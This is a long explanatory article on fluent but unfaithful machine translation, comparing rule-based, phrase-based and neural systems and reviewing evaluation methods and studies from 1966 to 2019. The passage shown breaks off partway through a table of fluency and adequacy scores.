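# Fluent but unfaithful neural machine translation: the warnings and the evidence

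## How the three kinds of system translate, and how faithfulness is judged

Machine translation uses a computer program to turn text in one language (the source) into text in another (the target). Developers have built three main kinds of system. Rule-based systems apply dictionaries and grammar rules that people write. Phrase-based systems, the best-known statistical kind, assemble their output from phrase pairs that a program has counted in translated texts. Neural systems, which displaced both from about 2016, use a single trained network to produce the translation piece by piece. Large language models used for translation are also neural systems.

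Evaluators usually judge a translation on adequacy and fluency. Adequacy, also called accuracy or faithfulness, is how much of the source's meaning the translation conveys. Fluency is how natural and grammatical the translation is to someone who has not looked at the source. A translation that reads well but does not convey the source's meaning is called fluently inadequate. Such output is hard to catch because the people who most need a translation cannot read the original.

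How easily a system produces a fluent but unfaithful translation depends on how the system works. One short German sentence can illustrate the differences. Koehn (2018), in *Decoding*, a set of lecture slides, uses *er geht ja nicht nach hause*, "he does not go home". The meaning depends on *nicht*, "not". The particle *ja* adds a sense of "after all" that English usually leaves out.

### Rule-based systems

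The textbook chapter *Machine Translation Engines* (1994) divides a full rule-based system into analysis, transfer and synthesis (now more often called generation). Analysis of the German sentence begins with a dictionary lookup. Dictionaries list verbs under the infinitive, so an inflection rule must first replace the *-t* in *geht* with *-en* to give *gehen*, "to go". A parser then uses a German grammar to build a tree with *gehen* as the head, *er* as the subject, *nach hause* as the destination, and a feature marking the whole clause as negative.

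Transfer relates this German tree to an English one. Dictionary rules pair *gehen* with *go*, *er* with *he* and *nach hause* with *home*. Other rules copy features such as negation, much as the chapter's examples carry over definiteness and aspect. The particle *ja* needs its own rule, which might delete it. Generation then uses an English grammar. English does not negate *go* directly, so the grammar adds *do* with a third-person ending, producing *he does not go home*. The negation is explicit throughout, so a developer can inspect it, and if it disappears, a particular rule caused the loss.

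Real systems fell well short of this. The same chapter prints a German bulletin about polluted beaches as translated by a cheap commercial program that had no English grammar of its own. Holidaymakers "must calculate isolated with impairments of the bath joke", and the word *Badeverbot*, a ban on bathing, was left untranslated. No reader would take that for sound English. The chapter also describes the opposite case, a hypothetical system with a perfect English grammar. Every sentence it produced would be well formed, so it could only make mistakes of accuracy. Rules could therefore in principle produce fluently inadequate text too, but nobody had such a grammar.

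Writing the rules takes a lot of work. OpenLogos' *Introducing the Logos Model* describes a commercial system with about 15,000 rules for English, used mainly to work out what verbs mean in context, and estimates that covering all the verbs of a language would take well over 100,000. Rule-based translation is still used where translated text is scarce. Kulik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Precision over Scale*, built a translator from Polish into Silesian, a regional language of Poland, with 31,757 word pairs and 2,349 grammatical rules. It runs on Apertium, an open-source platform whose modules analyse word forms, look them up in a bilingual dictionary, adjust order and agreement, and inflect the result (*Inferring Shallow-Transfer Machine Translation Rules from Small Parallel Corpora*, 2014). In the three-word Polish phrase for "machine-translating system", the analysis finds two,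 nine and two possible readings for the words, and a set of constraints then removes all but one for each. Most of the translator's errors come from words with the same spelling. In the Polish for "your father worries too much", it read *martwi* ("worries") as the word meaning "the dead".

### Phrase-based systems

Statistical systems replace the hand-written rules with probabilities, which a program estimates from texts that people have already translated. Brown and colleagues (1990), in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, set out the basic formula. With *f* for the foreign sentence and *e* for a candidate English translation, the system picks

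ê = argmax over *e* of P(*f* | *e*) · P(*e*)

This follows from Bayes' theorem, which gives P(*e* | *f*) = P(*f* | *e*) · P(*e*) / P(*f*), where P(*f*) is the same for every candidate. The language model, P(*e*), measures how probable *e* is as English. The translation model, P(*f* | *e*), measures how well *e* accounts for the foreign sentence. Fluency and faithfulness therefore each have their own term. The candidate *he goes home* has a high P(*e*) but a low P(*f* | *e*), because the German sentence contains *nicht* and translated texts include few cases where German has a negation and English has none.

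Phrase-based systems apply the idea to short runs of words. Koehn's example translates *er* as "he", jumps ahead to render *ja nicht* as "does not", goes back for *geht*, "go", and ends with *nach hause*, "home". The score is a product:

∏ᵢ φ(f̄ᵢ | ēᵢ) · d(startᵢ − endᵢ₋₁ − 1) · P(*e*)

Here φ is the score of a phrase pair in the phrase table, and *d* scores the jump from the end of the previous source phrase to the start of the next. With the German words numbered one to six, the jumps for the four phrases are 0, 1, −3 and 2. The language model scores each new English word based on the few words before it. A strong language-model score can outweigh a weak phrase score, so the separate translation term encourages faithfulness but doesn't guarantee it.

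Koehn counts 2,727 matching phrase pairs for these six words in a table built from European Parliament proceedings, including "under house" for *nach hause*. Keeping only the top 20 per phrase still leaves 202 pairs. The program cannot try every combination, so it uses beam search, which extends many partial translations at once and keeps only the most promising at each stage. The program also records which source words it has already translated.

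### Neural systems

A neural system drops the division into two models. It produces the output as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the probability of the whole translation is

P(*e* | *f*) = ∏ₜ P(*e*ₜ | *e*₁, …, *e*ₜ₋₁, *f*)

For the German sentence, the network first computes a probability for *he* given the source, then for *does* given the source and *he*, then for *not* given the source and *he does*, and so on to a marker that ends the sentence. Every factor depends on the source *f*, so a network can learn to translate faithfully. But no factor measures faithfulness alone. Suppose that after *he* the network gives *does* a probability of 0.6 and *goes* 0.3. Each probability reflects both what the network has learned about German negation and what it has learned about typical English sentences, and nobody can tell from the number how much each contributes. If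 the search picks *goes*, *home* is a likely next word, and the result is flawless English with the opposite meaning.

Most early neural translators consisted of an encoder, which turns the source words into lists of numbers, and a decoder, which produces the output. Attention connects the two. Before predicting each output token, the network computes a weight for every source word and uses the weighted average of their lists in the prediction. Ideally, when the output token is *not*, most of the weight is on *nicht*. The search is again a beam search. With a beam of four, the program keeps the four most probable partial translations, extends each with every possible next token, and keeps the four most probable results.

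Bentivogli, Bisazza and colleagues (2016), in *Neural versus Phrase-Based Machine Translation Quality*, wrote that rule-based systems manipulate knowledge explicitly and that the inner workings of statistical systems can still be understood, but that the neural process was "totally opaque to the analysis". A neural system has no phrase table to show where a wrong word came from.

The networks of that time were recurrent, meaning that they read the sentence one word after another. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the Transformer, which computes attention among all the words of a text at once. This made training much easier to spread over many processors, which made much larger networks practical. Large language models are Transformers trained to predict the next token in enormous general collections of text, most of which are not translations. To get a translation, the user writes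 an instruction. For example, Kulik and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 a short instruction in Polish to translate the sentence into Silesian and return nothing else. The formula stays the same, except that *f* now includes the instruction.

### Why adequacy and fluency have separate scores

The separation is older than any of the statistical systems. The US government's Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) funded an experiment by the psychologist John B. Carroll. ALPAC's *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations* (1966) starts from the premise that a translation's two main characteristics, intelligibility and fidelity, are conceptually independent, so a translation could be highly intelligible and still inaccurate.

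Carroll took six English translations of a Russian book, three human and three mechanical, and had sentences from them rated by 18 Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian and 18 other raters who did. Raters scored intelligibility from 1 (hopeless) to 9 ("reads like ordinary text"). To measure fidelity, Carroll had raters study the translated sentence, then read a careful translation of the original and score how much the original told them that the first version had not. A high score meant low fidelity, and raters had to give the maximum of 9 whenever the original completely changed or reversed the meaning, as it would if the translation had lost a *nicht*.

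The two ratings moved together almost perfectly, so for readers of machine translation in 1966, bad English was a fairly dependable sign of bad content. The machine translations averaged between 4.73 and 5.72 for intelligibility and the human ones between 7.36 and 8.30, and the translations ranked in the same order for fidelity. The two scores gave different information for only a few sentences.

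The US Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) arrived at a similar pair of scores in the 1990s for more practical reasons. In *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies*, White, O'Connell and O'Mara (1994) recount that the agency's first evaluation, in 1992, used panels of professional translators. The agency found it hard to assemble enough of them for a week, and even harder to get them to agree. Later rounds used ordinary English speakers. To score fluency, they judged whether each sentence read like good English, without seeing a correct version. To score adequacy, they judged how much of the information in each fragment of a professional translation was present in the machine's output. Both judgments used a five-point scale, which the evaluators converted to scores from 0 to 1.

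In January 1994 the French-to-English systems scored between 0.339 and 0.554 for fluency and between 0.548 and 0.786 for adequacy. The Spanish and Japanese ranges were also higher for adequacy. The two scales measure different things, so the size of the gap is not very meaningful, but the systems of the time seem to have conveyed rather more than their English suggested. In a comparison limited to one statistical system and twenty passages, IBM's CANDIDE nearly matched the best French system, the commercial product XLT, on fluency (0.524 against 0.554) but clearly trailed it on adequacy (0.638 against 0.786).

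Both methods can fail to penalize invented content. ARPA's adequacy score depends on whether the reference's information appears in the output, so a translation with all of it plus a made-up clause could still get full marks. On ALPAC's scale, a translation with more information than the original received a 0, one step better than a perfect match, on the assumption that the translator had added something helpful.

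### BLEU, COMET and MQM

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so since 2002 researchers have relied heavily on BLEU, an automatic score from IBM. BLEU calculates what proportion of the output's single words and two-, three- and four-word sequences also occur in a human reference translation. It combines the four proportions over a whole test set and lowers the score if the output is too short. BLEU measures overlap in wording, which reflects meaning only to the extent that the two go together. Suppose the reference is *he does not go home*. The incorrect output *he does go home* matches on all four of its words and two of its three word pairs, while the correct translation *he is not going home* matches on three of its five words and none of its pairs. The penalty for shortness lowers the incorrect version's score by about 22 percent, but that version still comes out well ahead on these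 counts.

The same ambiguity affects comparisons between systems. On one set of 854 sentences, Kulik and colleagues' rule-based Silesian translator scored 36.7 out of 100 on BLEU, against 21.8 for Google Translate and 20.0 for GPT-5.4. It also led on a set of literary texts, but Google Translate was ahead on an older, widely published test set, 17.7 to 14.9. A mismatch with the reference translation may be a Polish word left untranslated, which a Silesian reader would understand, or it may be a changed meaning, such as "them" in place of "us".

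Learned metrics are designed to measure meaning more closely. COMET, introduced in 2020, is a neural network trained on translations that people have scored. It uses the source, the output and a reference to predict the score a person would give. Some versions work without the reference, which makes them a form of quality estimation. COMET can give a high score to a good paraphrase that BLEU would mark down. However, it combines adequacy and fluency in a single number, and its reliability depends on the languages and errors in its training data. Kulik and colleagues chose not to use it for Silesian because they feared the results would be misleading.

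The most detailed method is error annotation under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Professional translators compare the output with the source, mark each faulty stretch of text, and assign it a category and a severity. They record accuracy errors (mistranslation, omission, addition) separately from fluency errors such as bad grammar or spelling. A weighting common in research deducts one point for most minor errors and five for most major ones. MQM can show when a translation lost points only for accuracy errors, and unlike the ARPA adequacy score, it has a category for additions. It is expensive, and annotators often disagree about where an error begins and how serious it is.

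### Types of unfaithful output

Several kinds of error recur in the literature. The examples below are made-up outputs for the same German sentence.

| Type | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission (under-translation) | Source content is missing from the translation | "He goes home." |
| Over-translation | The output translates some source content more than once | "He does not go home, does not go home." |
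| Detached hallucination | The output is largely unrelated to the source | "The committee approved the budget on Tuesday." |
| Oscillatory hallucination | The output repeats a phrase over and over | "He does not go to the house of the house of the house of the house" |

A hallucination in general is output content with no basis in the source, and it can be as small as one invented adjective in an otherwise correct sentence. An error of any of these types is critical if it could cause harm, such as a wrong dose or a lost negation. A reader without German would immediately question two of the four outputs in the table, the over-translation and the oscillation. Nothing in "He goes home" would make that reader suspicious, and the sentence about the committee might look odd only in context.

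Hallucination and mistranslation are harder to tell apart in real output. In spring 2026, Google Translate translated a Polish sentence meaning "you can also contact us by phone" into Silesian with the word for "understand" in place of "contact" and "them" in place of "us". Kulik and colleagues describe the system's output as plausible but hallucinated, and trace many of its mistakes to translation through English. Under a stricter definition of hallucination, both words are mistranslations, because each corresponds to a word in the source. Studies define the boundary differently, which makes their hallucination rates hard to compare.

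## What rule-based and statistical practitioners warned about

People who had built or studied the older kinds of system raised four separate objections to neural translation, often in the same paragraph:

- Content is lost: the output omits or changes part of the source's meaning.
- Good style hides the errors, because the sentence gives a reader no reason to doubt it.
- Nobody can predict what the system will do with a new sentence, or find out afterwards why it did it.
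- Nobody can repair an error by editing a rule or a phrase-table entry.

Some of these claims could be true and others false. Counting errors can show whether content is lost, but only an experiment on readers can show whether good style hides the loss. A system that nobody can inspect might still be the most accurate one available. Who made the claims and when also matters, because most of the critics sold or developed translation software or translated for a living, and from 2017 they could draw on published comparisons.

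### The warning of late 2016

Philipp Koehn led the development of Moses, the standard open-source phrase-based toolkit. In *The State of Neural Machine Translation (NMT)*, a blog post from about late 2016, he cautioned that a neural system may choose words that fit well together but "have little to do with the source sentence". He called such errors capricious and gave no examples or counts. He also listed other drawbacks, including small vocabularies, poor results with little training data, and weeks of training on special hardware. He expected researchers to solve most of these problems at least partly within one to three years.

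Koehn had interests on both sides. The post appeared on the website of Omniscien Technologies, a vendor whose systems he had helped build. Those systems relied on specialized terminology and hand-written rules for dates and currencies, which he said neural systems could not yet accommodate. But his colleagues at the University of Edinburgh had built the neural systems that won most language pairs in that year's WMT competition, the field's main annual contest, and he called the gains significant. His warning came after neural systems had won on overall quality but before his own experiments on the point. In June 2017, *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles) reported that neural systems sacrificed adequacy for fluency on text unlike their training data.

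### SYSTRAN's change of method

SYSTRAN had sold rule-based translation for decades, and for many years had also offered a version that corrected the rule-based output statistically. In October 2016 it released neural demonstration systems for 32 language pairs. Its chief technology officer, Jean Senellart, recalled in Slator's *Systran Goes Neural, Lets You Try It* that the company had noticed enthusiasm building in universities and "decided to jump" about two years earlier. Around the same time, in mid-2014, the Korean company CSLi announced that it would buy SYSTRAN, according to CSA Research's *Neural MT Leaves the Lab for Beta and Third-Party Assessment*.

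In *SYSTRAN's Pure Neural Machine Translation Systems*, Crego, Kim and colleagues (2016) argued that a neural network learns the grammar and meaning it needs from whole sentences, and that the gains were largest between very different languages, such as English and Korean. To test whether the old rules were still useful, the team trained a network to correct the rule-based system's Korean output, giving it both the English sentence and the rule-based draft. It scored about as well as a network that saw only the English. The team concluded that the correcting network was essentially translating from the source, and that the draft helped only early in training.

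SYSTRAN also hired an evaluation company, CrossLang, whose translators ranked competing translations of 100 sentences for each test. They preferred the neural output to SYSTRAN's previous product by a net 17.3 points from English into French, 13.2 from English into Korean and 5 from French into English. However, they preferred Google's and Microsoft's services to the new system for French into English.

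A count of errors in 50 sentences translated from English into French says more about adequacy. The figures below combine minor and major errors.

| Type of error | Neural (SYSTRAN) | Rule-based | Statistical (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong choice of meaning | 35 | 73 | 36 |
| Missing or duplicated words | 15 | 6 | 5 |
| Word order and fluency | 5 | 44 | 30 |
| All errors, including other types | 83 | 139 | 89 |

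The neural system made the fewest errors overall, but it beat Google's statistical system only because its output was more fluent. In the two rows that concern meaning, it made 50 errors against Google's 41. Thirteen of the 50 were missing words or phrases, compared with 4 for each of the older systems. The sample is small and the companies used different training data, so the count cannot show how much of the difference is due to the method, but it fits the critics' description of much better sentences with content missing. The rule-based system made 79 errors in the same two rows, so for SYSTRAN's own customers the change probably also improved adequacy.

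Crego and colleagues acknowledged that missing words were the most salient error. Their reviewers found about half of the omissions acceptable, which the team took as a sign that the system could "summarize and get to the point" as a human translator would. They also wrote that neural output is so fluent at first glance that it distracts people from its downsides. In one example from their appendix, an Italian sentence begins "I totally disagree", and its French translation begins "I completely agree". In another, a French hotel guest complains about a window that closed badly, noise, poor sleep and a dull breakfast. The neural translation was "The room was very clean and the room was very clean." Google's version was clumsy but kept the complaint: "street window will not close, very very noisy and slept badly."

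The SYSTRAN team attributed such defects to data and design. The system handled very long sentences badly because the training data had none, so they planned to add markers for text that continues. It mistranslated single words and headlines for a similar reason, and they proposed creating artificial examples. They had already added a training penalty for attention weights that departed from a separate program's word alignments. They judged the penalty's effect by overall scores, which do not show whether omissions became rarer.

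Other developers of neural systems also responded to the warnings mainly by pointing to overall quality. *OpenNMT* (2017), which introduced an open-source toolkit, cited "remarkable improvements" over rule-based and statistical systems, especially in human evaluation. It relied on reports that Google and SYSTRAN had published on their own products.

### Comments after the first comparisons

Mikel Forcada of the University of Alicante was a founder of Apertium, the rule-based platform behind the Silesian translator, and had co-written a 1997 paper on an early neural design. In *Making sense of neural machine translation*, a guide for translators, Forcada (2017) noted that evaluators usually found neural output much more fluent than statistical output, but that a very fluent translation may not be adequate. He linked the typical errors to the way a network represents words, as lists of numbers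 that are similar for words with related meanings. A system may therefore write "Norway" where the source has "Tunisia", an error that Arthur and colleagues had reported in 2016. The sentence still reads well, so a reader without the source is unlikely to notice the error.

Forcada also listed errors that anyone would notice. Systems that build unfamiliar words from fragments had translated the Czech for "yachtswoman" as "yachtamaker" and the Czech for "multisport" as "multifight". He reported favourable results too, including the finding by Bentivogli and colleagues that neural machine translation made 17 percent fewer word-choice errors than statistical systems in their English–German test.

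Andy Way, a prominent statistical researcher, is hard to count among the critics. In *On the Complementarity between Human Translators and Machine Translation*, Aragonés Lumeras and Way (2017) argued that people would remain the most critical part of the process for many years, but they were writing about statistical systems and explicitly excluded neural ones from the comparison. By 2018, according to Comelles Pujadas (2022) in *Machine Translation and the Assessment of Translation Quality*, Way was describing neural quality as very high. By then he was complaining that traditional automatic scores did not reflect how much neural systems had improved.

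OTTIAQ, Quebec's professional order of translators, took a more cautious position in 2019. Its statement *Machine Translation* describes neural output as often surprisingly fluent and free of the old gibberish, with errors that are "now more subtle and semantically based". OTTIAQ concludes that people can use machine translation to get the gist of a text, but that only a qualified translator can determine whether the result is accurate, and that any text for publication needs a qualified translator. The short statement is good evidence of what the profession thought, but it adds no independent measurement, since OTTIAQ's members sell translation services and the statement gives no examples or figures.

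### Scott's comparison with Logos

Bernard Scott spent thirty years on the Logos system, whose developer, Logos Corporation, dated from 1969. In *The Logos System* (1989), he reported more than 40 installations. In *Translation, Brains and the Computer* (2018), he compared Logos with rule-based, statistical and neural systems as they were in 2016 and 2017. He acknowledged that he was showing Logos at its best, and wrote that no claim that it was the better system in general "could be defended".

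One of Scott's test sentences was "The sounds of his heart sound sound", which uses the same word as a noun, a verb and an adjective. Logos translated it into German as *Die Geräusche seines Herzens klingen solid*, with all three parts of speech correct. Google's neural system produced *Die Klänge seines Herzens klingen* ("the sounds of his heart sound"), dropping the final adjective. Scott marked the gap with a blank but did not comment on it, although the objection is about this sort of omission. He described the result as some improvement on Google's statistical version, which ended in *Ton Ton* ("sound sound", both nouns). Google's neural French, *Les sons de son son du son du cœur*, was obviously broken and worse than its statistical French.

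In several of the tests, a neural system did as well as Logos or better. In "He said that was not the case at all", Logos wrongly parsed "that" as a conjunction and left the French clause without a subject, while Microsoft's statistical and neural systems both got it right. Comelles Pujadas describes a test with the ungrammatical sentence "The weather bureaus all reports that the winter will be mild". Of eight systems, only Logos and two neural ones treated "reports" as a verb and made it agree with the plural subject.

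In the notes to his book, Scott also gave neural translation credit. He noted that Google's neural system had corrected an error he had criticized in its statistical predecessor. For a sentence about nations that had signed an agreement and changed their minds, he acknowledged that Microsoft's neural system had given the best translation, but he had printed Microsoft's statistical output instead to demonstrate the point of the exercise. Examples selected this way can show that an error is possible, but not how often any system makes it.

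Scott blamed the failures of statistical and neural systems on their lack of linguistic knowledge, but did not single out fluent translations that fail to convey the source's meaning. Rule-based developers left little writing about this problem in particular. Forcada gave it a sentence, and SYSTRAN's team described it while launching a neural product. Rule-based developers wrote more about control.

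### Prediction, inspection and repair

PROMT, a Russian vendor, advertised its rule-based system as "predictable and deterministic", with full control over terminology and style, and its statistical system as more fluent and "human-like". It had combined the two approaches in a hybrid in 2010. A later product, PROMT Neural, analyses a text and selects neural or rule-based translation for each piece of it. These are sales claims, and the earlier ones concern statistical systems, not neural ones. Neural systems are also normally deterministic, since with fixed weights and an ordinary beam search they produce the same output for the same input. They differ from rule-based systems in that a developer cannot work out the output in advance by reading the weights.

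Ordinary users could see that neural translations were harder to inspect. Forcada pointed out that in 2017, a person who moved the mouse over a Google translation could still see which source phrase had produced which target phrase if the language pair used the statistical system. For neural pairs, Google highlighted only the whole sentence. SYSTRAN's customers required links between source and target words, so the company estimated them with heuristics and displayed the estimates. Koehn wrote that with a phrase-based system there was "still some hope" of tracing a bad translation to its cause and fixing it, but little hope with a neural one. Koehn and Knowles likewise wrote that the reasons for a neural system's word choices were buried in large matrices of numbers.

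Once developers have traced an error in a rule-based system, they can edit the rule that caused it. In a statistical system, as Aragonés Lumeras and Way explained, they can insert the client's preferred terms first and have the system translate the rest of the sentence around them. This guarantees that the terms appear in the translation, but lowers automatic scores by a few points. Koehn noted that neural systems did not yet have an equivalent mechanism.

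Scott, however, thought that repair was a problem for every kind of system. As a set of rules grows, new fixes begin to undo old ones, until the system becomes too complex to improve. He thought the only legitimate measure of a system's potential was whether it could absorb fixes without end. He argued that Logos could do this because of how it stored its rules. Logos converts each word into a code for one of about 1,000 grammatical and semantic types, then looks up the resulting string of codes in a store of patterns. A rule applies only when the input matches its pattern, so a new rule should rarely disturb the others. Comelles Pujadas agreed that complexity was a serious problem for rule-based systems, but added that statistical and neural systems have it too. If Scott was right about ordinary rule-based systems, developers' ability to edit them was less of an advantage than it seemed.

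One of SYSTRAN's two answers to the problem of repair was to put some rules back. Its software replaced names and numbers with placeholders before translation and restored them afterwards. Crego and colleagues showed that copying a number unchanged can still introduce an error. Korean uses units of 100 million, so copying the "1.4" of "1.4 billion" into the Korean sentence gives 140 million.

The other answer was further training. The team took a general English-to-French system and trained it on 4,393 additional lines of medical text. One pass took less than 50 seconds and brought the system within 0.91 BLEU points of one that had taken more than 17 hours to train from scratch on all the data. This was a quick way to improve a system for a whole field such as medicine. But further training adjusts the whole network, so a customer who reported a lost negation could not be sure that more training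 would fix that error, or that sentences the system already translated correctly would stay correct.

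## Side-by-side comparisons, 2016 to 2019

Between 2016 and 2019, several research groups translated the same sentences with a neural system and an older one and compared the results. Their figures can be used to test the critics' claim that neural systems lose content. Most of the groups compared the neural system with a phrase-based one. Few included a rule-based system, and the most informative study to include one comes from Ghent University.

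### English to Dutch with all three kinds of system

In *A Fine-grained Error Analysis of NMT, PBMT and RBMT Output*, Van Brussel, Tezcan and Macken (2018) compared how three systems translated 665 English sentences into Dutch: SYSTRAN's rule-based Enterprise Edition 7.5, Google's phrase-based system and Google's neural system. The sentences came from non-fiction, journalism and organisations' external communication. Annotators with a background in linguistics marked accuracy and fluency errors separately.

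| | Rule-based | Phrase-based | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy errors | 1,309 | 741 | 472 |
| Omissions | 43 | 115 | 62 |
| Omissions invisible in the output alone | 3 | 26 | 43 |
| Semantically unrelated words | 0 | 9 | 44 |
| Fluency errors | 1,831 | 1,531 | 719 |
| Sentences without errors | 81 | 130 | 217 |

The rule-based and phrase-based translations come from an error collection that the Ghent group built in 2014, while the neural translations date from June 2017. Some of the neural system's lead may therefore reflect three more years of data and engineering. The neural system still did worst in two rows, invisible omissions and unrelated words, and its later date makes those results harder to dismiss.

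The neural system made 36 percent fewer accuracy errors in total than the phrase-based system and 64 percent fewer than the rule-based system, SYSTRAN. Much of its advantage over SYSTRAN came from ambiguous words, which SYSTRAN translated in the wrong sense 580 times and the neural system 117 times. On ordinary published text, the neural system also rarely added content that wasn't in the source. It made only two such additions, compared with 39 by the phrase-based system and 61 by SYSTRAN.

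Omissions followed a different pattern, with the rule-based system making the fewest. Of its 43 omissions, 37 were function words such as articles and prepositions. The neural system made 62 omissions, 53 of which involved content words, and it dropped more words at a time (1.5 on average, against 1.1 for the other two).

The researchers extracted every sentence with an omission, and an annotator judged from the Dutch alone whether something was evidently missing. The annotator could not detect 7 percent of the rule-based omissions, 23 percent of the phrase-based ones and 69 percent of the neural ones. In one neural example, the English describes a project "with which we would like to collaborate more effectively", but the Dutch means "with which we collaborate more effectively", turning a wish into a fact. A much less serious neural omission dropped "me" from "Grossman told me".

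The neural system made fewer accuracy errors in total, but a larger share of them were impossible to see in the output. Invisible omissions made up 0.2 percent of the rule-based system's accuracy errors, 3.5 percent of the phrase-based system's and 9 percent of the neural system's. They also became more frequent, rising from one in every 26 sentences with the phrase-based system to one in every 15 with the neural system. These figures may be too low, because the annotator knew that each sentence had something missing and an ordinary reader would not.

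Van Brussel and colleagues did not run the same visibility test on mistranslations, which were far more common than omissions in all three outputs. They created the category of semantically unrelated words for translations that could never be right for the source word. The neural system translated "grace", in a sentence about a billboard that would "grace the streets of Glasgow", as *grazen*, which is Dutch for "to graze". A Dutch reader would probably notice that error. The annotators also marked 226 content words in the neural output as poor word choices on fluency grounds, against 91 in the phrase-based output, and these often coincided with mistranslations. Many of the neural system's wrong words therefore gave readers some sign of an error, unlike most of its omissions.

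### Tests that a rule-based system won

A rule-based system scored higher than Google's neural system in a study from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. In *A Linguistic Evaluation of Rule-Based, Phrase-Based, and Neural MT Engines*, Burchardt, Macketanz and colleagues (2017) used a test suite, a collection of sentences that each contain a known grammatical or lexical difficulty. They tested Lucy, a commercial rule-based system, along with Google's phrase-based system from February 2016, its neural system from November 2016, and several research systems. Lucy averaged 75 percent correct from German to English, against 73 percent for Google's neural system, and 83 percent against 76 percent from English to German.

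Lucy, a rule-based system, won both times because of its results on verbs. About 70 percent of the test items covered tense, aspect and mood, often by running through the forms of a verb, and developers of rule-based systems write these forms into their grammars. On the remaining items combined, the neural system led by a wide margin.

| | Items | Rule-based (Lucy) | Phrase-based (Google) | Neural (Google) |
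|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English, verb forms | 529 | 91% | 59% | 80% |
| German to English, other items | 248 | about 41% | about 18% | about 58% |
| English to German, verb forms | 600 | 96% | 41% | 82% |
| English to German, other items | 220 | about 47% | about 19% | about 59% |

Burchardt and colleagues cautioned that their test items did not reflect how often each difficulty occurs in real text, and that they were not looking for an overall winner. They also ignored any error outside the difficulty being tested. For a German question meaning "Why did Mr. Muschler stop painting?", Google's neural system produced "Why did Mr. Muschler stop the strike?" They counted this as correct because the item tested the separable verb *aufhören*, "to stop". A high score is therefore evidence of good grammar, and only indirectly of adequacy.

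Some of the verb items show how a grammatical error can change the meaning but leave the English fluent. The German *Ich hätte nicht lesen gedurft* means "I would not have been allowed to read". Lucy and Google's phrase-based system translated it correctly. Google's neural system produced "I should not have read", and two of the research systems produced "I wouldn't have read". Both are good English but omit the idea of permission. The open-source phrase-based system also failed, but its output, "I would not have read gedurft", contains an untranslated German word that would alert a reader to the error.

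The other well-known rule-based win came in the 2016 WMT competition, where PROMT's system won the English-to-Russian task "by a wide margin", according to the organisers' slides, *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation* (2016). Judges ranked up to five translations of a sentence side by side, and the organisers combined these rankings into an overall order. PROMT finished alone in first place, ahead of a second group that included the University of Edinburgh's neural system and two anonymous online services. Edinburgh's system won or tied for first in the other seven tasks it entered.

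PROMT won despite a lower BLEU score than Edinburgh's. A system that learns its wording from translated texts is more likely to match a reference translation than one with hand-written rules. *Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16* (2016) reports that synthetic training data had also raised Edinburgh's BLEU scores by at least 4 points in both Russian directions.

The result is weaker evidence about faithfulness, because the judges ranked whole translations and did not score adequacy separately. PROMT's system also did much worse in other directions, finishing in the third group from Russian to English and the fifth from English to German. The Russian-to-English result also depended on which sentences were tested, because WMT's test sets then mixed text written in the source language with text that people had translated into it. *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation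 Test Sets* (2019) separates the two, using a different set of human scores. PROMT came narrowly first on sentences originally written in Russian and eighth on sentences translated into Russian. Users mostly want translations of original text, so the official ranking may have placed the rule-based system too low.

Neural systems soon surpassed this result. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) re-evaluated output from WMT 2019, and two translators judged a neural English-to-Russian system on a par with the human reference translation. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), the 7-billion-parameter system Shy-hunyuan-MT led the automatic ranking for the same language pair, and Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro came third.

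### Neural against phrase-based systems

Comparisons with phrase-based systems are easier to interpret, because researchers usually compared systems from the same year and sometimes trained them on the same data. Bentivogli and colleagues compared one neural system with three phrase-based ones, using their English-to-German translations of TED talks from a 2015 competition. Five professional translators corrected each system's output for the same 600 sentences, making as few changes as possible. Each translator corrected 120 sentences from each system, so that no system could benefit from a lenient corrector.

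The neural output needed 26 percent less editing than the best phrase-based output. Word order improved most. The neural system had 173 misplaced words or phrases, against 354 for its closest competitor, and it misplaced 70 percent fewer verbs. One of the smallest gains was in placing *nicht* ("not"), which the neural system misplaced 10 times and the three phrase-based systems 12, 10 and 7 times. In one case, a speaker had concluded that something "just did not work for systematic reasons". The neural system put *nicht* before "for systematic reasons", so the German meant that it did work, but not for systematic reasons. Both positions are grammatical, so choosing the right one requires understanding the speaker's point.

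The study cannot show whether the neural system left out more words. Its count of lexical errors combines missing, extra and wrong words, because researchers had found these hard to tell apart automatically. *A Multifaceted Evaluation of Neural versus Phrase-Based Machine Translation* (Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena, 2017) has the same limitation. It compared the best neural and phrase-based entries from WMT 2016 in nine language directions, with 1,999 to 3,000 news sentences in each.

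Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena estimated fluency with perplexity, a number that falls as a text becomes more probable under a language model. Perplexity was about 10 percent lower on average for the neural output. A program then compared the output with a reference translation and sorted the errors.

| Change in errors, neural against phrase-based | Out of English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong inflection | −14.6% | −7.9% |
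| Wrong word order | −12.8% | −11.9% |
| Missing, extra or wrong words | −0.6% | −1.4% |

Nearly all of the improvement was in grammar and word order. In the row closest to adequacy, the neural systems were barely better, and from Russian to English they made 5 percent more errors. The program compared each sentence with only one reference, so it counted legitimate synonyms as errors, which may have hidden some progress. Bentivogli and colleagues measured the 17 percent drop for German using corrections of the actual output.

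Professional translators reached a similar conclusion about educational texts. In *A Comparative Quality Evaluation of PBSMT and NMT using Professional Translators*, Castilho, Moorkens and colleagues (2017) trained phrase-based and neural systems for a project on translating online courses. They used the systems to translate 1,000 English segments into German, Greek, Portuguese and Russian. Two or three translators per language corrected the output, rated its fluency and adequacy from 1 to 4, and marked errors.

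| | Fluency, phrase-based | Fluency, neural | Adequacy, phrase-based | Adequacy, neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 2.60 | 2.95 | 2.85 | 2.79 |
| Greek | 2.86 | 3.08 | 3.44 | 3.46 |
| Portuguese | 3.15 | 3.22 | 3.73 | 3.79 |
| Russian | 2.70 | 3.08 | 2.98 | 3.12 |

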